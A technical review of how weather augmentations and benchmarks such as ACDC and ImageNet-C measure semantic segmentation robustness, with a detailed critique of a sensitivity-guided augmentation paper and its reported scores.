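When a model trained on Cityscapes does worse on ACDC, the drop may not come from weather alone. The streets and camera also differ, and ACDC includes rural roads and highways, whereas Cityscapes shows city streets. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that location is not a factor because both datasets come from central Europe, which would let ACDC isolate the effect of visual conditions. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024) likewise uses ACDC on the assumption that the two datasets otherwise differ little. Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, count location, weather and sensor as three separate changes between Cityscapes and ACDC.

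The published scores support Schwonberg and colleagues, at least for fog. They trained a segmentation network, DeepLabv2, on ACDC's clear-weather photographs and tested it on the bad-weather ones. Sakaridis and colleagues had tested the same type of network after training it on Cityscapes.

| DeepLabv2 trained on | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (clear) | 33.5 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 30.1 |
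| ACDC's clear photographs | 65.2 | 51.9 | 52.8 | 32.4 |
| Difference | 31.7 | 7.4 | 12.6 | 2.3 |

Neither model was trained on labelled photographs of bad weather, yet the one trained on clear Swiss photographs scored almost twice as high in fog as the one trained on Cityscapes. At night the two scored nearly the same. Most of DeepLabv2's difficulty with ACDC's fog photographs therefore seems to come from something other than fog, while its difficulty at night does seem to come from darkness. The comparison is rough because Schwonberg and colleagues used the validation photographs and their own training settings, whereas the Cityscapes model's scores are for the test photographs. The Cityscapes version of DeepLabv2 was also unusually poor in fog, but even RefineNet, the best of the five Cityscapes models that Sakaridis and colleagues tested there, reached only 46.4.

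Another experiment by Sakaridis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. DeepLabv3+, a newer network, scored 45.7 in fog after training on Cityscapes and 68.7 after training on ACDC's labelled foggy photographs. Training on ACDC's rainy photographs, which contain no fog by the recording rules, gave 65.2. The rainy photographs therefore produced a gain of 19.5 points, compared with 23.0 for the foggy ones. Rain and fog both lower contrast, which probably explains part of this gain, but the model had also adapted to ACDC's roads and camera.

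A method that adapts a model to unfamiliar roads or cameras could gain several points on ACDC without helping with weather. The labelled clear-weather photographs make it possible to check for this by testing a model in fog and in clear weather at the same places, with and without a new augmentation.

| | Fog | Clear weather, same places |
|---|---|---|
| Without the augmentation | 45 | 65 |
| With the augmentation | 49 | 68 |
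| Gain | 4 | 3 |

The gain specific to fog is

$$(49-45)-(68-65)=1\ \text{point}.$$

The other 3 points would still help a driver, but they come from better segmentation in general. A score on Cityscapes can't replace the clear-weather column, because it doesn't measure how well the model handles the new roads and camera.

Even the remaining one-point difference may not mean that the augmentation helps more in fog. Without the augmentation, the model falls 55 points short of a perfect score in fog and 35 points short in clear weather. The augmentation removes 7.3% of the shortfall in fog and 8.6% in clear weather, so by this measure it helps slightly more in clear weather. The difference is also less certain than either gain, because it carries the errors of both. If each gain has a standard error of 0.7 points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.0 points,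 as large as the difference itself.

The matched photographs don't eliminate all differences in camera setup either. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Reflections or dirt on the glass may therefore cause part of what looks like a weather effect in those three conditions.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

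Software can add fog to any labelled photograph, so a simulated test keeps the place and camera the same and needs no new labels. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked whether models rank in the same order under simulated corruptions as in real weather. They measured the mIoU of segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, first on ACDC and then on Cityscapes validation photographs degraded by the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 of 5.

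The table shows the Pearson correlation between the simulated and the real scores. It is 1 if all the models lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The last column gives its square, which is the share of the variation in real scores accounted for by a linear fit on the simulated scores.

| Simulated corruption | Real photographs | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
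| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

ImageNet-C has no simulated rain to compare with real rain. The result for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes photographs lighter. The result for fog is more disappointing, because simulated fog predicts scores in real fog much less well than simulated frost does, even though the frost program only overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice on the photograph.

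Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect models in moderately similar ways. Alternatively, the frost test may mostly measure how good a network is in general, and better networks may also do better in fog. The same could be true of snow. The simulated flakes leave the ground bare, as overlays generally do, and Agnihotri and colleagues remark that the simulated and real pictures look different to a person. The correlation between models' scores on clean Cityscapes photographs and their ACDC scores would help here, but they don't report it.

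The correlations also come from a fairly small group of models. The paper lists 26 combinations of network design and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) for Cityscapes. If these models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. The difference between fog and snow is probably real, but the true correlation for fog could be anything from zero to moderately strong. Many of the models are closely related, so the uncertainty is even larger.

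Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. That conclusion seems too strong given their own results for fog and night. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, repeats that simulated corruptions can stand in for real changes. It also finds that networks with transformer backbones, a newer design, perform much better under simulated corruption than those with convolutional ones. If they also perform better in real weather, that alone would produce a substantial correlation between simulated and real results.

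### Why the correlation says little about augmentation

The models in the correlation study differed in design but all had ordinary training on Cityscapes. An augmentation study instead keeps the design fixed and changes the training images.

Suppose three networks score 40, 50 and 60 in simulated fog and 30, 40 and 50 in real fog. The correlation is perfect, and each extra point in simulation goes with an extra point in reality. The second network is then trained on images with a uniform haze like the one in the simulation. Its simulated score rises from 50 to 60, but its real score rises only from 40 to 41, not to the 50 expected from the original trend, because real fog thickens with distance. Adding this retrained network to the original three still gives a correlation of 0.88, so the correlation can easily stay high even when an augmentation hardly helps in real fog.

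An augmentation can produce nearly the same images as the program that makes the test images, so training on its output is in effect training for the test. A new backbone has no particular connection with that program.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that models tended to do better on a test corruption when it was closer to the alterations produced by their training augmentation. They represented each image alteration as a point in a feature space, where alterations with similar effects lie close together. Their measure, the Minimal Sample Distance, is the distance from the test corruption to the nearest of a set of alterations sampled from the augmentation.

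Minimal Sample Distance uses the distance to the closest sampled alteration rather than the average distance, so it favours wide-ranging augmentations, which are more likely to produce something close to the test corruption. Suppose three alterations sampled from one augmentation lie at distances of 2, 9 and 10 from a certain kind of fog, and three from another all lie at 5. The first augmentation is farther away on average (7 against 5) but has the smaller Minimal Sample Distance (2 against 5). A worst-case search could increase this distance if it replaced moderate alterations with extreme ones, or reduce it if random sampling rarely reached the relevant kind of fog.

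Mintun and colleagues then built an alternative benchmark, ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$, from corruptions chosen to be far from ImageNet-C's in feature space. Recent augmentations improved robustness much less on this benchmark. This supports Modas and colleagues' explanation that PRIME succeeds because its training images resemble the corrupted test images.

Augmentation could still help in real weather despite this finding. If resemblance matters, training images that closely resemble real fog should help in real fog. But a test with ImageNet-C's fog measures resemblance to a cloud texture. Mintun and colleagues also used simulated corruptions, so their results don't show which augmentation comes closest to real weather.

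### How the choice of test reverses a ranking

The choice of real photographs can change which model wins. HRNet beats DeepLabv2 on Cityscapes, 80.4 to 65.1, but when Sakaridis and colleagues tested both Cityscapes models on ACDC, DeepLabv2 came out ahead, 38.0 to 35.3. The order also varies by condition, with HRNet ahead by 4.9 points in fog and 0.3 in rain but behind by 5.1 in snow and 9.5 at night.

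The same happens with domain adaptation methods, which train on labelled images from one domain and unlabelled images from the target domain. Schwonberg and colleagues gave several of these methods the same pre-trained encoder. When adapting from the computer game GTA5 to Cityscapes, DAFormer scored 68.0, well above AdaptSegNet's 59.5 and ADVENT's 59.2. When adapting from clear to bad weather within ACDC, AdaptSegNet and ADVENT both beat DAFormer. An augmentation method can also lead in some conditions but not others. The method in *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) beats its rivals in fog, rain and snow but not at night.

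Averaging over conditions hides such differences, and how the average is calculated can change which method scores higher. The table shows scores from Sakaridis and colleagues for DMAda and MGCDA, two methods that adapt models to night driving, with averages of the separate conditions added.

| | DMAda | MGCDA |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 50.7 | 45.9 |
| Rain | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| Snow | 48.9 | 50.5 |
| Night | 32.7 | 40.8 |
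| Average of fog, rain and snow | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Average of all four | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| Published score for all of ACDC | 47.9 | 48.9 |

MGCDA wins overall only because night counts. Someone who wants a model for daytime weather should choose DMAda.

The last two rows differ because the published score adds up each class's pixels over all the photographs before dividing, instead of averaging the four conditions. This can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the denominator of a class's IoU is 100 pixels in fog and 10 at night. One model gets 90 of them right in fog and 1 at night, for IoUs of 90% and 10%. Another gets 70 and 8, for IoUs of 70% and 80%. The second model has the better average, 75% against 50%, but the first has the better pooled score, 91/110 (83%) against 78/110 (71%).

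Averaging over classes can mislead similarly. At night, most of the Cityscapes models that Sakaridis and colleagues tested labeled almost none of the sky correctly, and HRNet's IoU for sky was 0.1. Sky is one of 19 classes, so a method that only teaches a model to label the dark area at the top as sky can raise mIoU by about 4 points.

DANNet and GCMA both adapt a Cityscapes model with unlabelled night photographs from Dark Zurich. On ACDC's night photographs, DANNet has a mean IoU of 47.6 and GCMA has 42.9. Sky alone accounts for 3.0 of the 4.7 points between them, because DANNet's IoU for sky is 78.7 and GCMA's is 22.4. GCMA is better on people (57.9 against 49.9), cars (72.1 against 65.9) and traffic lights (43.6 against 31.4), all of which matter more to a driver than sky.

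### Tuning on the test domain

Every augmentation has settings to choose, such as the range of fog densities or the strength of the colour changes. *ICM* (2026), a paper on adapting models from clear to bad weather, uses ACDC's validation photographs to choose them. That is reasonable in domain adaptation, where the method already trains on unlabelled ACDC photographs. It is a problem in a zero-shot test, because the settings reflect how well each option worked in Swiss fog through ACDC's camera, even if the model trained on no ACDC images.

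Suppose method A can use light or heavy fog, and method B has no settings to choose.

| | Cityscapes validation | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, light fog | 78 | 44 |
| Method A, heavy fog | 76 | 47 |
| Method B | 77 | 46 |

If the researchers choose the setting on Cityscapes, they pick light fog, and method A loses by 2 points on ACDC. Choosing it on ACDC instead leads them to pick heavy fog, and method A wins by 1 point. Differences of this size occur in practice. In the foggy Cityscapes experiments described earlier, raising the simulated fog density from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered mIoU on real fog by 1.7 points.

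Trying many settings also produces gains by luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and chance shifts each validation score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the ten will on average score 1.5 points above its true level. If researchers tune their own method this way but run a rival only once, with its default settings, their method will on average seem 1.5 points better on the validation photographs even when the two are equally good.

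ACDC's secret test labels protect against this kind of luck, because a lucky validation score doesn't carry over to new photographs. Settings that suit ACDC better would still have an advantage on the test set, since its photographs come from the same country and the same camera. Many studies also report validation scores, for which the labels are public. For a fair zero-shot comparison, researchers would have to give every method the same number of trials and choose all the settings on images from elsewhere, such as BDD100K's bad-weather photographs, despite the errors in their labels.

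## Which approach does better on real fog, rain, snow and night?

Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024) report the closest thing to a direct comparison on real bad weather in *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*. They trained PSPNet, a convolutional segmentation network, on clear Cityscapes photographs with several kinds of augmentation, then tested each version zero-shot on ACDC. Their method uses the current model to set how strongly the training images are altered. It beat RandAugment by 9.8 points of mIoU in fog and 5.4 in both rain and snow, but scored 4.7 points lower at night.

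The method doesn't select the hardest images, so the daytime result doesn't show that worst-case augmentation does better. A version that applied the same alterations without using the model to guide them scored slightly higher on ACDC as a whole. Zheng and colleagues didn't include AugMax in their comparison, and Wang and colleagues didn't test AugMax on photographs of bad weather. The results therefore bear more on whether guidance from the model helps than on worst-case search itself.

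Zheng and colleagues rewrote the paper and published it in 2025 as *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation*. The equations and scores here come from the 2024 version.

### How the guided method chooses strengths

The method uses 24 types of alteration. Twelve make one channel of the image lighter or darker, the channels being red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. Ten shear, shift or rotate the image, counting each direction separately, and the remaining two add noise and blur. Every type has a strength $\alpha$ from 0 (no change) to 1 (the most severe version). For a channel value $v$ in the range from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$,

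$$v'_{\text{lighter}}=\alpha v_{\max}+(1-\alpha)v,\qquad v'_{\text{darker}}=\alpha v_{\min}+(1-\alpha)v.$$

At a strength of 0.5, lightening raises a brightness of 80 to about 168. Darkening lowers it to 45, using the minimum brightness of 10 that Zheng and colleagues set to avoid completely black images. For a grey pixel, lightening the brightness channel is the same calculation as adding uniform white haze with a transmission of $1-\alpha$. The method therefore trains on images close to crude simulated haze, although it wasn't designed to simulate weather.

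For each type, the method looks for strengths to which the model is sensitive, meaning that accuracy falls a lot while the images change only a little. It measures accuracy as mIoU on altered validation images. To measure how much the images have changed, it uses the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the features that a separately trained network, Inception, extracts from the clean and the altered images. Write $S(\alpha)$ for the mIoU at strength $\alpha$ and $K(\alpha)$ for the KID. Zheng and colleagues combine the two in one curve:

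$$g(\alpha)=\frac{S(0)-S(\alpha)}{S(0)-S(1)}-\frac{K(\alpha)}{K(1)}+2\alpha.$$

The two fractions are the shares of the total accuracy loss and of the total image change that have occurred by strength $\alpha$. The term $2\alpha$ keeps the chosen strengths from bunching up too much. The curve starts at 0 and ends at 2, and with five levels the method picks the strengths at which $g$ reaches 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The steps are equal because the method is designed to make the smallest step between neighbouring levels as large as possible. Since the steps must add up to 2, the smallest one is largest when they are all equal.

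Suppose an alteration affects a model as follows.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Share of accuracy lost | Share of image change | $g(\alpha)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 1.87 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Interpolating between these points gives strengths of about 0.12, 0.25, 0.38, 0.58 and 1. Most are mild because this model loses accuracy before the images have changed much. If accuracy fell in proportion to the image change, the strengths would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

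Measuring each point on the curve of $g$ takes time because it requires running images through both the segmentation model and Inception. The method therefore starts with a straight line from 0 to 2 and reads five tentative strengths off it. It measures $g$ at the most uncertain of them, fits a smooth curve through the measured points, and repeats this until the uncertainty is small. It also uses only some of the validation images. In their 2025 version, Zheng and colleagues report that the analysis runs about ten times faster than earlier sensitivity analysis and needs about 200 times less storage. This makes it practical to redo the analysis during training, which they did four times, so the strengths can change with the model.

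For some alterations, the analysis barely changes the result. When Zheng and colleagues used it to darken the green channel, the four strengths below the maximum were 0.197, 0.397, 0.594 and 0.797. An evenly spaced grid would have given practically the same images without using the model. For lightening, the analysis did concentrate on mild changes, with strengths of about 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.62.

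### Why the method isn't worst-case

Each training image receives at most one alteration. Every type has a probability of 1/25, and the last 1/25 goes to unaltered images. Within a type, the probability of level $i$ depends on the model's mIoU at that level, $S_i$:

$$p_i=\frac{S_i^2}{\sum_j S_j^2}.$$

If the model scores 70, 60, 50, 30 and 10 at the five levels of darkening, the formula gives those levels probabilities of about 41%, 30%, 21%, 7.5% and 0.8%. Uniform sampling would give each 20%, and a worst-case rule would always use the darkest level. With the guided method, the darkest level appears in one training image in 3,000, compared with one in 125 under uniform sampling.

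Zheng and colleagues describe this rule inconsistently. In the caption to their overview figure, they write that levels on which the model does worse get a higher probability, and in the abstract they call the procedure adversarial training. But their equation favours levels on which the model does well, and they explain it that way too. They cite earlier evidence that segmentation models with better clean accuracy are also more robust, and say they want easier alterations while still including severe ones. As the equation is written, the method is model-guided augmentation with a preference for easy images, though it would be much closer to worst-case augmentation if their code followed the caption instead.

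### The scores in each condition

Zheng and colleagues almost certainly swapped the mAcc and mIoU column headings in their scores for individual conditions. In fog, for example, they list an mAcc of 48.64 and an mIoU of 64.65 for their method, but mIoU never exceeds mAcc. The same problem occurs in every row and condition. The headings in their overall results for ACDC are correct. The table in this report gives the corrected mIoU.

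| Training | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | All of ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.87 | 21.18 | 14.41 | 4.07 | 14.62 |
| AugMix | 32.68 | 27.82 | 21.25 | 10.91 | 22.15 |
| AutoAugment | 35.30 | 28.96 | 27.19 | 15.45 | 26.87 |
| TrivialAugment | 39.38 | 27.76 | 25.54 | 13.62 | 25.97 |
| RandAugment | 38.80 | 29.09 | 24.46 | 13.96 | 26.03 |
| Standard recipe | 47.13 | 32.64 | 29.89 | 8.47 | 25.83 |
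| Guided method | 48.64 | 34.53 | 29.91 | 9.22 | 26.34 |

(The standard recipe is the best training configuration that the software's maintainers had made available. Zheng and colleagues label it "SOTA", for state of the art.)

The swap changes whether the guided method beats the random methods in snow. With the correct mIoU, it leads AutoAugment by 2.7 points and TrivialAugment by 4.4. If the larger numbers were the mIoU, both would beat it by less than a point. The swap also made Zheng and colleagues understate their gains over the baseline. They report a relative improvement of 78.9% in fog, but the correct mIoU gives 113%.

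The larger numbers are still useful when read as mAcc. In rain, the guided method's mAcc is 49.68 and RandAugment's is 49.23, so on average the two models correctly label about the same share of each class's pixels. The guided model's mIoU is 5.4 points higher because it makes fewer false positives. It labels 82% of all pixels correctly, compared with 67% for RandAugment, which suggests that the RandAugment model mislabels large areas of common classes, such as road or building, as rarer ones.

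The overall column doesn't show the guided method's strength by day. The guided method averages 30.6 across the four conditions and AutoAugment 26.7, yet AutoAugment's overall score is 0.5 higher. As in the earlier example of pooled scores, this is presumably because pixels are added up across conditions before IoU is calculated. The guided model labels 68% of the night pixels wrongly, and in a pooled score those errors lower the IoU of classes it segments fairly well by day.

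These scores are all low compared with those of other networks. The ordinary HRNet that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on Cityscapes scored 35.3 on ACDC, well above every model in the table. The guided PSPNet beat it only in fog, by 48.6 to 38.4. At night, the same team's DeepLabv2 scored 30.1, almost twice as much as PSPNet with AutoAugment. The two teams may have used different photographs from ACDC, but gaps this large suggest that the network and its basic training matter more than which of these augmentation methods is used.

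### The same alterations without guidance

The guided method differs from RandAugment in both its list of alterations and how it chooses among them. Zheng and colleagues also trained a version that applied their own alterations uniformly, without sensitivity analysis. Comparing the guided method with this version comes much closer to isolating the benefit of the analysis. Two more versions kept the analysis but used only geometric alterations or only photometric ones, which change colour and brightness. The table gives mIoU in every column except the last, and the ACDC headings are again corrected.

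| Version | Clean Cityscapes | The 24 alterations | ImageNet-C corruptions | ACDC | ACDC, mAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guided method | 71.84 | 58.42 | 32.59 | 26.34 | 43.79 |
| No sensitivity analysis | 69.67 | 52.93 | 31.36 | 27.13 | 41.03 |
| Geometric only | 70.21 | 55.46 | 31.35 | 27.22 | 43.45 |
| Photometric only | 42.41 | 49.96 | 23.37 | 24.43 | 36.81 |

Sensitivity analysis raised mIoU by 5.5 points on the alterations used in training and by 1.2 on the ImageNet-C corruptions. On real weather it lowered mIoU by 0.8 and raised mAcc by 2.8. So it helped where the test images resembled the training images, but whether it helped on real photographs depends on the metric. The swapped columns, as printed, make the full method appear best on ACDC with an mIoU of 43.79, which may be why Zheng and colleagues concluded that every component helps.

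Zheng and colleagues report one score per model, with no spread over random seeds. A difference of 0.8 points could easily be noise, particularly on photographs so unlike the training data, so these results aren't good evidence that sensitivity analysis harmed the model in real weather, or that it helped. They also don't report separate scores for fog, rain, snow and night in this experiment, so the full method could have gained by day and lost at night, as it did against RandAugment.

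The model trained on geometrically altered photographs had the highest ACDC score of any that Zheng and colleagues tested, 27.22, even though rotating, shifting and shearing clear photographs produces nothing that looks like weather. It beat the photometric version, which trained on haze-like and darkened images, by 2.8 points. One possible explanation is that ACDC's roads and camera differ from those in Cityscapes, and geometric changes help a model cope with unfamiliar views. That would fit the earlier finding that most of DeepLabv2's difficulty with ACDC's fog photographs seemed to come from something other than fog.

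### The standard recipe and the weak baselines

Most of the guided method's daytime lead over RandAugment disappears when it is compared with the standard training recipe instead. That recipe beat RandAugment by 8.3 points in fog, 3.6 in rain and 5.4 in snow. The guided method improved on the recipe by only 1.5 points in fog, 1.9 in rain and almost nothing in snow. Zheng and colleagues mention that such recipes may include various augmentations but don't list the ones used for Cityscapes, so readers can't tell whether the guided method beat a recipe with strong random colour changes or one with hardly any.

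The guided method's lead over the standard recipe also shrinks as the test images become less like its training images. The lead is 6.4 points on the 24 alterations, 1.1 on the ImageNet-C corruptions and 0.5 on ACDC overall. This is the pattern to expect if much of the gain on simulated images came from training on similar changes.

Differences in clean accuracy make the comparison with RandAugment even harder to interpret.

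| Training | Clean Cityscapes | ACDC fog | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided method | 71.84 | 48.64 | 68% |
| Standard recipe | 69.86 | 47.13 | 67% |
| AutoAugment | 69.63 | 35.30 | 51% |
| AugMix | 66.74 | 32.68 | 49% |
| TrivialAugment | 45.68 | 39.38 | 86% |
| RandAugment | 45.25 | 38.80 | 86% |
| Baseline | 35.72 | 22.87 | 64% |

If these clean scores are right, RandAugment lost only 6 points in real fog while the guided method lost 23. That would mean RandAugment produced a very robust but poorly trained model, and better training might have put it ahead. Zheng and colleagues stopped training each model when its evaluation score levelled off, or after 160,000 steps at the latest, so some models may have trained for much less time than others.

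But some of the clean scores are probably wrong. The baseline has an mIoU of 35.7 on clean images and 44.5 on images with the 24 alterations, and the photometric version has 42.4 and 50.0. There is no obvious reason for a model trained on Cityscapes to do so much better on blurred, darkened or rotated photographs.

The decimal places in the clean scores support the same conclusion. Scores for the baseline, RandAugment, TrivialAugment and the photometric version include values such as 45.245, with a third decimal of 5, while the other PSPNet models' clean scores all have two decimal places. The four doubtful sets of scores may therefore be averages of two results, perhaps from one successful and one failed run. If RandAugment's true clean score were about 70, it would have kept about 55% of that score in fog, not much more than AutoAugment.

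This also weakens Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that geometric augmentation is essential for segmentation, which they infer from the photometric version's low score on clean images. The photometric version scored 29.4 points below the full method on clean images but only 8.5 points below it on the altered images, where its score looks more plausible.

AutoAugment and AugMix are safer to compare against because their clean scores look normal. The guided method beat AutoAugment by 13.3 points in fog, 5.6 in rain and 2.7 in snow. But the standard recipe, which uses no guidance from the model, also beat AutoAugment, by 11.8, 3.7 and 2.7 points. The random policies seem to have been a poor match for daytime weather, at least as Zheng and colleagues applied them.

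Zheng and colleagues also trained SegFormer, a newer transformer-based network. It scored 76.33 on clean Cityscapes photographs with the guided method and 76.30 with its standard recipe. They don't report ACDC scores for SegFormer, so the evidence for the small daytime advantage over the standard recipe comes only from PSPNet.

Their experiments also include a dataset with real haze, A2I2Haze, which ground robots recorded in clear and hazy conditions. It isn't a zero-shot test because the models trained on photographs from the same dataset. On its unaltered images, the standard recipe scored slightly higher, with an mIoU of 71.1 against 70.5. The published score doesn't separate hazy photographs from clear ones.

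### Bad weather or unfamiliar roads?

Zheng and colleagues tested the same models on the India Driving Dataset, which they chose for its different traffic and scenery. If an augmentation mainly helped with weather, its gain over the baseline should be larger on ACDC than on Indian roads.

| Training | Gain on ACDC | Gain on Indian roads |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 7.53 | 7.95 |
| AutoAugment | 12.25 | 10.13 |
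| TrivialAugment | 11.35 | 11.92 |
| RandAugment | 11.41 | 11.31 |
| Standard recipe | 11.21 | 10.69 |
| Guided method | 11.72 | 12.03 |

The gains are nearly the same on both datasets. Only AutoAugment gained noticeably more on ACDC, by 2.1 points out of 12.3. Most of each improvement seems to come from repairing a weak baseline or from better handling of unfamiliar photographs in general.

Testing on ACDC's clear photographs from the same places would give better evidence than this, because the Indian images have their own difficulties and a point of mIoU on one dataset isn't equivalent to a point on the other. Combining the conditions also hides a large effect at night, where the guided method gained 5.2 points and AutoAugment gained 11.4. Still, the guided method's 11.7-point gain on ACDC shouldn't be described as 11.7 points of weather robustness.

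### Why night comes out differently

Zheng and colleagues suggest that their method does poorly at night because it darkens too few training images. Lowering the brightness is one of 25 equally likely choices, so it applies to 4% of images, and weighting by squared mIoU makes the darkest versions even rarer. They propose sampling dark images more often.

The other methods' scores don't fit this explanation very well. The published AugMix leaves out brightness changes, yet it scored 10.9 at night against 9.2 for the guided method. The standard recipe also scored badly at night, at 8.5, although it had no such sampling rule. Whatever held back the guided method probably affected ordinary training too.

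A more promising explanation is that solarizing can make the sky darker than the road, while the guided method's darkening never changes which is brighter. The sky is usually brighter than the road by day but often darker at night. For example, darkening a sky of brightness 230 and a road of 90 with a strength of 0.8 gives 54 and 26, so the sky is still brighter. Solarizing inverts bright values, so the sky becomes 25 and the road stays at 90. The result looks unnatural, but it has a dark sky above a lighter road, as in a photograph of a lit street at night.

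AugMix, AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment all use solarizing in their usual form, and all four beat both the guided method and the standard recipe at night. Zheng and colleagues considered adding other colour operations from methods like AutoAugment, but thought these overlapped with their own changes to hue, saturation and brightness. However, simple lightening and darkening can't reproduce the effects of solarizing and colour inversion.

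Errors in labelling the sky could plausibly explain RandAugment's lead at night. The guided model labelled 32% of night pixels correctly and the RandAugment model 54%, a difference big enough that it must involve large areas of the image. Sakaridis and colleagues found that ordinary Cityscapes models can miss nearly all of the night sky. Labelling all of it correctly would add up to 5.3 points of mIoU, more than RandAugment's night lead of 4.7. It would also raise the scores for other classes, because the model would no longer label sky as buildings or trees. However, Zheng and colleagues don't report scores by class, so this remains a guess. A simple test would be to train a model using RandAugment without solarizing and compare its IoU for sky.

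The same operations might explain why the random policies do worse by day. A model that learns that the sky may be dark and the road bright can no longer rely on the sky being brighter, a clue that still holds in fog and rain. The model trained with AutoAugment labelled 95% of pixels correctly in clean images but only 55% in rain, compared with 82% in rain for the model trained with the standard recipe. If this explanation is right, solarizing helps or hurts depending on the condition, whether a method draws it at random or searches for it.

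### Noise, blur and the frequencies in fog

Some augmentations could reduce accuracy in fog while making a model more robust in other ways. This argument uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as a gradual change from dark road to bright sky, and high frequencies are fine ones, such as the edges of a lamp post. Most of the contrast in an ordinary photograph is in the low frequencies. Random pixel noise is about equally strong at every frequency, so it hides the weaker, fine patterns first, and blur removes them directly. Training on noisy and blurred images therefore encourages reliance on broad patterns.

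Fog affects those broad patterns too. Write $\hat x(k)$ for the strength of the pattern with frequency $k$ in a clear image. Uniform haze with transmission $t$ changes it to

$$\hat x'(k)=t\,\hat x(k)\quad\text{for every }k\neq 0,$$

and shifts the average brightness, which is the component at $k=0$. With a transmission of 0.5, every pattern loses half its contrast, whether fine or broad. Real fog thickens with distance, so it also adds a broad pattern of its own, a gradual brightening towards the horizon. A model that has learned to trust broad patterns could mistake this for part of the scene. Fine edges on nearby cars and pavements, meanwhile, remain fairly clear.

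By this argument, training on random or adversarial noise may lower accuracy in fog. The concern doesn't apply to searching for the worst-case fog density, because the resulting images contain the same broad brightening as real fog. "Worst-case augmentation" includes both adversarial pixel noise and adversarial weather, so poor results in fog from the first wouldn't be evidence against the second.

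Zheng and colleagues' results show no sign of a large effect of this kind. The guided method used noise or blur on 8% of its training images and still had the highest score in fog. The published AugMix, which uses neither, scored 16 points lower. But the two methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter, and 8% may be too little to do harm. Testing the guided method without noise and blur would give a clearer answer.

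### Searching for the worst rain

In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) search for rain that raises the loss of an image classifier or object detector. They start with an image of randomly scattered dots, shift it in many small steps and add up the results. This stretches each dot into a streak, much as a camera's exposure blurs a falling drop. They then add the streaks to a clear photograph. Gradient ascent adjusts the settings for the dots and for the direction, brightness and smoothness of the streaks, and the search keeps the rainy image with the highest loss. Limits on the number of dots and the size of the changes keep the rain looking natural.

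This search can adjust far more settings than a search over fog density. If one pixel in a hundred starts a streak, a photograph of 500 by 500 pixels contains 2,500 streaks, each with its own brightness. By the earlier estimate for small changes, gradient ascent over 2,500 independent settings raises the loss by $\sqrt{2500}=50$ units, compared with 1.54 for the worst of ten random draws, so random sampling would almost never produce rain this harmful.

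Real rain would almost never produce it either. The search can put a bright streak across the part of an object that the classifier relies on, while real drops fall independently of the classifier. Much of the training could therefore go to arrangements that don't occur. A search restricted to the rainfall rate, wind direction and lighting would be weaker, but it would find conditions that a driver might meet.

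The images also leave out most of the effects that simulated rain usually lacks. Zhai and colleagues' rain generator doesn't model environmental lighting or the reflection and refraction in the streaks, and it doesn't make the road look wet.

Zhai and colleagues train a deraining network, which tries to remove the rain from a photograph before the classifier or detector processes it. They train it on mixtures of several adversarial rain layers, so that the rain is varied as well as difficult, and report that the adversarial rain improves deraining. But the classifier and detector don't learn from the harder images, so this doesn't test worst-case augmentation as defined here. Even a good deraining network might remove the streaks but leave a wet road unchanged.

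In *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024), researchers at the company neurocat start from a model's failures but do not train on the worst case. They first look for driving conditions in which the model is weak, then apply physics-based augmentations for those conditions, using depth maps to place fog around objects and segmentation maps to place reflections on wet streets. Finally, they tune the augmentation settings to maximize the model's performance. The search for weak spots resembles adversarial augmentation, but the tuning is meant to produce images that help the model, as in AutoAugment. The researchers also conclude that the best strategy depends on the model and the data, so Zheng and colleagues' ranking may not hold for every network.

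A useful experiment would train the same network with one realistic weather simulator, using either random settings or the worst of several draws, and test both versions on photographs from a source not used in training. CSCR, the method in *Weather oriented domain generalization of semantic segmentation*, could be a starting point. It randomizes both the general lighting of bad weather and the cues specific to each condition. On driving datasets covering fog, night, rain and snow, it raised mIoU by more than 9 points on average over a model trained only in fair weather. Adding a search over CSCR's settings would show whether training on the hardest images works better than drawing images at random.

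## How much does randomly sampled weather help on real weather?

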